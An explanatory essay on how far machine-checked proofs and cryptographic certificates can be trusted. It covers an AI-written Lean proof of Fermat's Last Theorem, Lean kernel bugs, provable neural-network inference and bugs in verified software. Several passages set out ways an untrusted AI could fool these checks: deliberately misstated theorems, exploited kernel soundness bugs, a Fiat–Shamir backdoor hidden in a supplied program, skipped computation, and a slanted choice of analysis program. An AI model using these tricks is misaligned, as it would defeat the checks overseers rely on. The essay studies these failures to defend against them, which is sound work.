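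The kernel also checked that the cases fitted together, so a missing case would have left the whole theorem unproved. It is enough to prove Fermat's theorem for the exponent 4 and for every odd prime. On his blog Xena, in *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that the new code's main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. An earlier formalisation covers the regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the two together cover every odd prime.

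Prove2Me's own check was weaker because it compiled each card separately against the statements of the cards it relied on. A circle of cards, each relying on the next, could in principle have passed. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform and then built everything as a single Lean project. They set the build to fail if the theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that Lean proofs normally start from.

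Claude took the overall split from a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and the opening step from the Imperial College blueprint. Mathematicians had already found the main intermediate statements, though the agents still had to break them into thousands of smaller ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later is better evidence that AI can find a split for an unsolved problem.

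### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Like any checker, the kernel can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post on Xena. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean that look right, but the formal statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

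People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are all odd. Then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ would be even and *c*ⁿ would be odd, so the two could never be equal, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of a worthless theorem.

Some formal statements cover less than the papers they accompany. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results. Still, readers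 can easily be misled if they hear only that a paper "comes with Lean code".

How much people have to read to check a theorem's formal statement depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, whose code human experts review. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial AI-written code, including definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

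He considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the classification false, such as leaving a group off the list. It is much weaker evidence against a definition loose enough to admit groups that don't belong on the list, because such a definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

Mistaken definitions further down the graph do less harm. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of Claude's proof with the papers it follows. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a "modular" elliptic curve by geometric properties, whereas the Lean code requires only that two sequences of numbers match. Asher found no formal proof in the code connecting the two definitions. This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's theorem, because the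 theorem's statement doesn't mention elliptic curves, and none of the differences Asher examined pointed to an error. But anyone who wanted to use the result about modular elliptic curves elsewhere would first have to find out exactly what the code proves.

An AI could also misstate a theorem on purpose. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines the plus sign on whole numbers to mean multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof of "1 + 0 = 0", and its standard commands display the theorem in that form.

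Lean's comparator tool guards against this trick. The user writes a "challenge" file containing the statement without a proof, and the AI supplies a "solution" file. Comparator confirms that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge, using only the axioms the user allows, and replays the proof through the kernel. It would reject Rute's example, because the challenge file would use ordinary addition. The Fermat proof passed this test. The user still has to make sure that the challenge states the intended theorem.

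### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026, people found two bugs that could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of July 22, an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and it didn't affect comparator.

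The second bug was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour of the report. The Lean (2026) release notes of July 28 confirm that an attacker could exploit this bug even against comparator.

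Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Users can define types whose objects contain other objects of the same type, as a tree contains smaller trees. To process some of these definitions, the kernel generates a helper type. If none of the definition's parts used a particular parameter, the helper type omitted that parameter and the kernel didn't check it. The disproof hid an invalid expression there. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, so the disproof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Nanoda did check that parameter, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, which the hidden expression exploited.

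Two independently written checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake on a proof submitted in good faith. But someone looking for weaknesses can find a different bug in each and exploit both in one proof. Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would therefore be a poor way to estimate the risk from an adversary.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) blames Lean's design. He created the rival proof assistant Isabelle and prefers a 1970s design in which programs can construct theorems only through a small set of trusted functions, and no complete proof has to be stored for others to recheck. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, though he adds that Isabelle has had bugs too. De Moura thinks the episode shows that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs and the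 latest version of nanoda had already fixed one of them. He seems right that a second checker makes an attack harder, but nanoda did not protect anyone still running the previous week's version.

Lean proofs can bypass the kernel's step-by-step checking of heavy calculations with a shortcut called native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This adds the compiler and runtime software to the trusted base. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, used the shortcut to get Lean to mark a very short false proof as checked. The flaw that allowed this affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it wasn't in the kernel. Proofs that use native evaluation rely on an extra axiom, so comparator rejects them if the user permits only the three standard axioms.

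Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and also proved it consistent. This consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out ordinary programming mistakes in its checking rules. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof, so relying on it still means partly trusting that kernel. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner used AI to make a second version in Rust that uses neither.

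These extra checks take little computing time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used Con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But de Moura expects more false proofs, and told users after the Collatz episode that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs" (Openwall, 2026). *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers.

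Buzzard looked for such tricks in the Fermat code. The Next Web reports that he had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He then read the roughly 100 lines it found, which only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. Kumar's exploit needed a program that dealt with the kernel directly, so these lines were a sensible place to look.

### Why the code can't go into the library

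Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was right, and he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from Claude's work, but the speed impresses him. If agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects them to check new research as it appears and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" without a complete published proof. The Next Web estimated that the run cost $300,000 by applying the list price of a comparable model to the run's six billion output tokens. For comparison, Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years.

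He is continuing his own project. He had also promised his funders he would add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and create a document in which people can explore the modern proof, and Claude's code does neither.

Mathlib can't take the code as it stands, partly because people would have to review it. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, one of the library's maintainers, says Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written submissions because most of them are poor. About 3,000 submissions are already open.

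The code also falls short of Mathlib's standards. Claude listed the problems in an assessment that Anthropic requested about two weeks after the run. Many of the major theorems appear only in the restricted form that Fermat's theorem needs, whereas Mathlib's standards call for proving each one once in general. About 40% of the theorem statements are exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Proving each card in isolation made it easier for dozens of agents to work at once but left a great deal of duplication.

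The people who had started the 8-dimensional sphere packing project had the same problem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tried to clean up the AI-generated code, then decided to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. The paper argues that when a theorem is not seriously in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards. Well-chosen definitions and lemmas matter far more for that purpose than for correctness.

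DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem" because so many unreadable proofs use up human readers' limited attention. But a machine-checked proof can settle whether a theorem is true even when hardly anyone understands the proof. Avigad and colleagues, who share much of the concern about readers, give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The written proof that some solutions blow up in finite time is mostly incomprehensible, but the accompanying Lean proof leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

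A badly organised proof is therefore good enough for someone who only needs to know that the root statement is true, but maintaining it takes a lot of work. When the Fermat code moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of those needed individual repair.

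## Can an entire computation be certified from end to end?

A theorem covers every case, but people often only need to know that one run of a program gave a particular answer. Running the program again takes as much computation as the first run and is impossible if the inputs are secret. People who use Lean's native evaluation don't check the run and instead trust the compiler and the processor. Cryptographers have a better method. They attach a certificate to the answer that lets a checker confirm the whole run, including the connections between its steps, without repeating it.

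### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose an untrusted computer multiplies two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns the product *C*. The ordinary method takes 1,000³ multiplications, which is a billion. Freivalds found a much cheaper check in 1979, which Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, presents to students. The checker picks a column *r* of 1,000 random 0s and 1s and tests whether

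*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes three products of a matrix and a column, or about 3 million multiplications.

A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *AB* − *C* has an entry *d* that isn't zero. At least half of all possible columns *r* expose the error, by a pairing argument that the course page *FreivaldsTrick* gives for arithmetic on single bits. Pair each column with the one that differs from it only in the position that multiplies *d*. In the row containing *d*, the two results differ by *d*, so they can't both be zero, and at least one column in each pair exposes the error. Twenty tests with fresh columns leave a chance of at most 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million, of missing it, and take about 60 million multiplications.

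*r* must stay hidden from the computer until it returns *C*. Otherwise, if the first two entries of *r* were both 1, the computer could add 5 to an entry in the first column of *C* and subtract 5 from the entry beside it. *C* would be wrong, but *Cr* would not change. More general proof systems also need the answer to be fixed before the random question is chosen.

### From a program to a short proof

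Freivalds' check works only for matrix products. For other programs, the untrusted party has to run a *prover*, a program that produces the certificate in four steps.

A person or a compiler first turns the program into equations, called *constraints*, that hold only if every step was right. Suppose the program starts with *s* = 3 and replaces *s* with *s*² + 1 a million times. Its *trace* is the list of values *s* takes, and each neighbouring pair must satisfy *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*ᵢ² + 1. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime. A choice between two branches also becomes an equation. If an insurer pays either 100 or 200, the payout is 100*b* + 200(1 − *b*), and the extra equation *b*² = *b* forces *b* to be 0 or 1.

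**Commitment.** The prover then commits to the trace by publishing a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find a different trace with the same fingerprint, and the prover can later reveal single entries with evidence that they belong to the trace. Checking a few random entries wouldn't be enough, because a cheating prover may need only one wrong step in a million. So the prover treats the trace as values of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial's values at more points, for example twice as many. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points, so changing a single step changes at least half of the committed values.

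**Random checks.** The constraints are now equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at a random point. If the degree is about 2²⁰ (a million) and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false equation passes with probability at most 2²⁰/2¹²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰⁴. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that picks from a set of about 2¹²⁴ points.

The checker must also confirm that the committed values come from a polynomial of low degree. A common test is FRI, which Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe as a series of foldings that each halve the problem. For example, to fold 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*² + 7*x*³, the checker picks a random number, say 10, and the prover uses it to merge neighbouring coefficients into 3 + 10 × 5 = 53 and 2 + 10 × 7 = 72. The new polynomial, 53 + 72*x*, has half as many coefficients.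 After 20 foldings, a polynomial with a million coefficients becomes a single number. The checker confirms the foldings at a few random places.

The methods described so far require the prover and the checker to exchange messages. With the *Fiat–Shamir* method, the prover instead computes each "random" question itself by hashing everything it has committed to up to that point. Anyone can recompute the questions later, so the proof becomes an ordinary file.

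Recursion can combine many proofs into one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can prove that it ran the checker on two proofs and that both passed. If a run is cut into 1,024 segments, ten rounds of merging in pairs reduce the 1,024 proofs to one. Each merge must also confirm that one segment ends in the state in which the next begins. *NanoZK* (2026) links proofs in the same way but doesn't merge them. It makes a separate proof for each layer of a neural network and uses a chain of hashes to tie each layer's output to the next layer's input.

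Systems of this kind are called SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow much more slowly than the computation. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about the prover's secret inputs except that the claim is true. People often use the label "zk" for systems that are only succinct.

### Proving ordinary programs

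Writing constraints by hand for every program is slow. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, instead uses one set of constraints that covers every instruction of a processor. Programmers compile ordinary code for that processor, and the proof shows that the machine carried out each instruction correctly. Two zkVMs in commercial use, RISC Zero and SP1, run RISC-V, an open instruction set.

Much of the recent progress has come from Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds and whose validators re-run every transaction in it. If they could check a proof instead, the network could handle more transactions without requiring more powerful computers. In July 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set out the Ethereum Foundation's criteria for real-time proving: 99% of blocks proved in 10 seconds or less, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts,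 with proofs of at most 300 KiB. By December, the 10-second target had been reached on the intended hardware and costs had fallen 45-fold, according to *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025).

Proving blocks now takes less hardware as well. In 2025 the startup Succinct used 200 graphics cards to prove blocks in 10.3 seconds on average, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. In October 2026 a trial on Ethereum's test network Sepolia took six to seven seconds with 16 newer cards, eight for each of two versions of the Ethereum software, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). Blocks on a test network may require less computation than real ones, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Validators in the trial still executed every block themselves.

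Under Gold's plan, validators would check about three proofs per block, from different zkVMs running different versions of the Ethereum software. This is the same precaution as checking a Lean proof with several kernels, and it has the same weakness against deliberate attacks.

### Proving what a neural network computed

People who send a prompt to an AI company can't tell which model answered. The company might have switched to a smaller one to save money. The company can publish a commitment to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and then use a succinct proof to show that an answer came from those weights.

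Until recently, certifying an entire computation took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token, or word fragment, from a model with 7 billion weights. A year later, Sable proved a 4,096-token text from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, but Solberg puts the cost at only 6.4 cents.

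The largest network proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, the system used. Its proofs are about 18.8 MB, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

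Solberg's comparison of the two systems shows how much a proof's guarantee depends on the exact claim being proved. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text. It doesn't cover random sampling, which most chatbots use, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the rule for stopping. But they aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

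Proving how a model was trained is much harder, because the proof has to cover every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *zkLLMPoT* proves a test score instead. The trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scored on them. As in Freivalds' check, the commitment comes before the test is known. The paper estimates that this proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations.

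| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training step, 10 million weights | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s | Liang and colleagues, on Kaizen |
| Test score on 512 tokens, 1.5 billion weights | 42 s | 19.9 MiB | 0.42 s | Liang and colleagues |
| A 4,096-token text, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | Solberg |

Most of these systems prove computations by a modified version of the model that companies normally run. Ordinary AI hardware rounds differently depending on the order of additions, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions in a standard text and scores 1.4 points lower on a broad test of knowledge. To use the proofs, a company has to serve this version to its customers.

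Other designs give up some certainty to avoid these drawbacks. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the normal model in place and proving a random sample of its operations to within rounding error. But at the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals only the values along selected paths through the network. Its prover commits to the whole run in about 6 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for the same 7-billion-weight model took 388 seconds.

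### How false proofs get through

In the insurance example, suppose the programmer forgets the equation *b*² = *b*. The honest program still produces valid proofs, and every ordinary test passes. But a dishonest prover can set *b* to −5, which makes the payout 100 × (−5) + 200 × 6 = 700, and the checker accepts the proof. The proof is correct for the constraints as written, but those constraints no longer describe the program.

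This kind of mistake has been common. The survey *SoK* (2024) lists 25 vulnerabilities caused by missing constraints on inputs and 34 caused by wrongly translating a program's logic into constraints. In 57 of these 59 cases, the constraints were too weak, which is more dangerous than being too strong, as it is for theorem statements.

Remainder arithmetic can also hide a missing constraint. With remainders after division by 7, 3 × 5 equals 1, so a prover could claim that the product is 1 unless another constraint keeps the numbers below 7. Sable's prime is about 2 billion, which a large network's sums can easily exceed, so Solberg had to prove a bound for every operation. In one of Solberg's tests, the checker rejected a forged proof but accepted it after a single bound was removed.

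A zkVM confines the problem to one set of constraints that many people can examine, but a mistake there affects every program the machine runs. *Introducing zkvmBlast*, from the security firm zkSecurity, describes a tool for finding such mistakes by *differential fuzzing*: giving several implementations the same generated inputs and looking for differences in their results.

The underlying mathematics can also be weaker than expected. Designers measure security in bits, and 100 bits means that an attacker needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Many zkVMs reached their targets only by assuming unproved conjectures about polynomials. In 2025 researchers disproved some of them, and Kadianakis warns that an advertised 100 bits "might actually be 80", which would make an attack about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation therefore set a deadline of the end of 2026 for reaching 128 bits without unproved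 conjectures. It also asked for a formal argument that recursion is sound, because each team joins its circuits in its own way, "with lots of glue in between". On December 6, 2026, the foundation urged users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their money. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system such services use, though the foundation considers the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

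In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on the Fiat–Shamir method. Security proofs for the method usually assume that the hash function produces truly random questions, but a real hash function is a program, and the program being proved can contain a copy of it. That program can then compute the question the prover will face and prepare values that satisfy only that question. The researchers used this to prove false statements in a widely studied type of succinct proof, whichever hash function the designers chose. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it gives the same outputs but has an accepted proof for a false output of the attacker's choice.

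The attacker needs control over the program, so the attack doesn't directly threaten a system like Sable, which proves only one fixed kind of network. The attack is more worrying if an untrusted AI supplies both the program and the proof. Even a complete test of the program's behaviour would find nothing wrong, because the rewritten program computes exactly what it should. Two defences are to let only trusted people or tools write the program, and to limit programs to computations too simple to contain the hash function.

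Some teams are trying to remove implementation errors by formal proof. Klaus and colleagues translated parts of the Rust code for two proof systems into Lean. They proved, for example, that one folding step in FRI computes the right formula and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. An AI prover proved two of the six theorems they had stated about another function, and the other four remained unproved. Humans still had to design the specifications and find the facts that stay true throughout each loop.

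The proof about the folding step applies to a simplified copy of the code, because the translation tool couldn't handle the original. The engineers judged the copy equivalent but didn't prove it. The proof also depends on the translation tools being correct, and an independent analysis found that one of them, Hax, changes the meaning of some Rust code. Similarly, FlashProve's designers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

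### A valid proof about invented patients

Ethereum suits these proofs partly because a block's inputs are already on a shared ledger, whereas most other computations start from claims about the outside world.

Suppose a drug company gives 100 patients a medicine and another 100 a placebo. In the medicine group 52 recover, compared with 50 in the placebo group, a difference that chance easily explains (*p* ≈ 0.78). Before the analysis, somebody changes 15 records in the medicine group from "not recovered" to "recovered". The program now compares 67 recoveries with 50 and reports a significant benefit (*p* ≈ 0.015). The company supplies a succinct proof that the published program, run on the committed data, gives this result. The proof is valid even though 15 of the recoveries are invented. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the fraud is harder to find, because outsiders can't check the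 records for suspicious patterns.

To narrow the gap, each clinic could cryptographically sign its records on the day it makes them, and the program could reject any record without a valid signature. The company could then no longer alter results by itself. It could still leave out clinics with bad results, unless the program also checked the records against a patient list fixed at enrollment. A clinic could also sign a record for a patient who never existed, so someone still has to visit the clinic and compare the records with the patients. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems attach proofs to their decisions and work from signed inputs, but it explicitly leaves the authenticity of those inputs out of scope. Song similarly excludes the truth of what outside tools report to a model.

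The program can also be unsuitable even when the data is accurate. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients on the medicine stop taking it because of side effects, and 36 of the remaining 60 recover. A program that ignores the dropouts reports a recovery rate of 60%, better than the placebo's 50%. A program that counts them as not recovered reports 36%. The company could prove that it ran either program correctly, so an AI whose goal was for the drug to succeed could choose the first one and still carry out every step of the computation correctly.

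## What still goes wrong in formally verified software?

A succinct proof covers a single run of a program. Engineers can also prove that a program's code meets its specification on every run, and over the past two decades they have done so for compilers, cryptographic libraries and the core of an operating system. Other engineers have since tried to break the verified software and found plenty of bugs, nearly all in the specifications, the tools, or the unproved code around the proved part.

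### A weekend attack on lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems about this version, called lean-zip, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, gives back the original. This theorem alone would also be true of a program that left all data unchanged. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

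*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on formally verified code in April 2026. The experimenter had a Claude agent look for bugs over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It also ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs, the verified code made no memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

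Claude did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems proved about it. A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking whether the archive was that long. As a result, a 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If the size stated in an archive is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program can write far more than 23 bytes into the reserved space. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so proofs about lean-zip rely on the unproved assumption that it is correct. But the attack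 reached the runtime through the parser, and a proof that the parser never requests more bytes than the archive contains would have ruled out both attacks.

### Compilers and servers

Compiler testers had seen the same pattern fifteen years earlier. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) present Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently mistranslated some valid program. CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program, but its errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. By early 2011, Csmith could find no mistranslation in CompCert's development version in about six years of processor time. No other compiler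 they tested did as well, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

For some difficult steps, CompCert uses unproved code the way Yudkowsky's Alice would use an oracle. The code proposes an answer, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, and the compiler can check the answer before relying on it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what users still have to trust, including the proof assistant Coq, in which people have found about one critical bug a year; the tool that turns Coq definitions into a runnable program; and the formal descriptions of C and of each processor's instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's designers exploited a Coq bug by accident, and they assume that nobody did so on purpose. That assumption would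 be unsafe if an untrusted AI had written the compiler.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, although mature systems without proofs have many such errors. They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the "shim layer" (the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk), two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

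One server was written as if a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. In another system, the algorithm depended on a reliable network, but nobody had proved that the shim provided one. The shim used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one.

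### The libcrux dispute

The company Cryspen develops two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, and has promoted libcrux as formally verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, does cryptographic audits and harshly criticises Cryspen, but Cryspen has fixed bugs that Kobeissi reported.

Nine of the thirteen bugs were in unverified code. One caused real decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects against quantum computers. Another was in hpke-rs, where a 32-bit message counter silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. If two messages were encrypted with the same key and counter value, an eavesdropper could recover parts of them. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) also describes a crash that a single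 malformed message could cause. The verified decryption routine correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it shut the program down instead of passing it on. The file already contained the code to handle the error correctly, but someone had commented it out.

The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs. One was a rounding mistake in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. To divide by *N* and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add *N*/2, divide, and drop the remainder. The specification always added 1,664, which is right for the formula just before this one but wrong for this one. In the one-bit case, where *N* is 2, this turned 0 into 832, when the standard requires 0.

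Libcrux's code rounded correctly, but the definition it was supposed to be proved against was wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", isn't quite right to argue that completing the proofs would only have shown the code correct against that definition. The code and the definition give different results, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the prover accept the module without checking it. A lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit also went unchecked, because the default settings skipped "slow" modules. Cryspen's status table listed both modules as fully verified.

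The order of events bears on how to judge each side:

- **November 2025.** Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux gave wrong results on some processors. The cause was in unverified code.
- **February 5, 2026.** Symbolic Software published its first findings, which were also in unverified code.
- **February 12.** Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. The same day, Cryspen published an advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, crediting Kobeissi with two of the reports. Symbolic Software answered with the two wrong specifications and the false lemma.
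- **March 7.** Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) put the total at eleven vulnerabilities. Kobeissi later raised it to thirteen.

Bhargavan's claim therefore came before the disclosures that seem to contradict it, although the specification errors had been in the files since August 2024. The claim still holds in a narrow sense, because the errors were in specifications and proofs, not in the code that users run. But according to the same post, every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, while Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever switched on the checks for slow modules. The status table would have misled users who relied on it. Bhargavan has since told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi.

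Bhargavan's description of where bugs turn up agrees with most of Kobeissi's findings. Bhargavan helped create HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is just over 1% of the total.

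Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differ mainly in how clearly they document what the proofs cover and whether they run the proofs automatically.

Three of these studies reported every bug they found by location:

| Study | Proved code | Specifications and proofs | Unproved code | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
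| Kobeissi | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| The lean-zip experiment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of these 31 bugs, 21 were in unproved code. The counts can't be used to calculate *f*, the share of failures that certificates could prevent, because nobody recorded how many bugs the proofs had already prevented. The counts also depend on where people looked. For example, Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base.

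### Mistakes in the specifications

Engineers at Amazon had proved properties such as memory safety for a library of basic C functions. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year rechecking the 169 proofs with different tools (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They found no new bugs in the library but several errors in the specifications. After they reported these, Amazon reviewed its other proofs and fixed many similar errors. One problem was that the specifications were also written in C, and some used variables that had never been given a value. Amazon's tool treated such a variable as "any value", but it has no meaning in standard C, so other tools couldn't interpret those specifications the same way.

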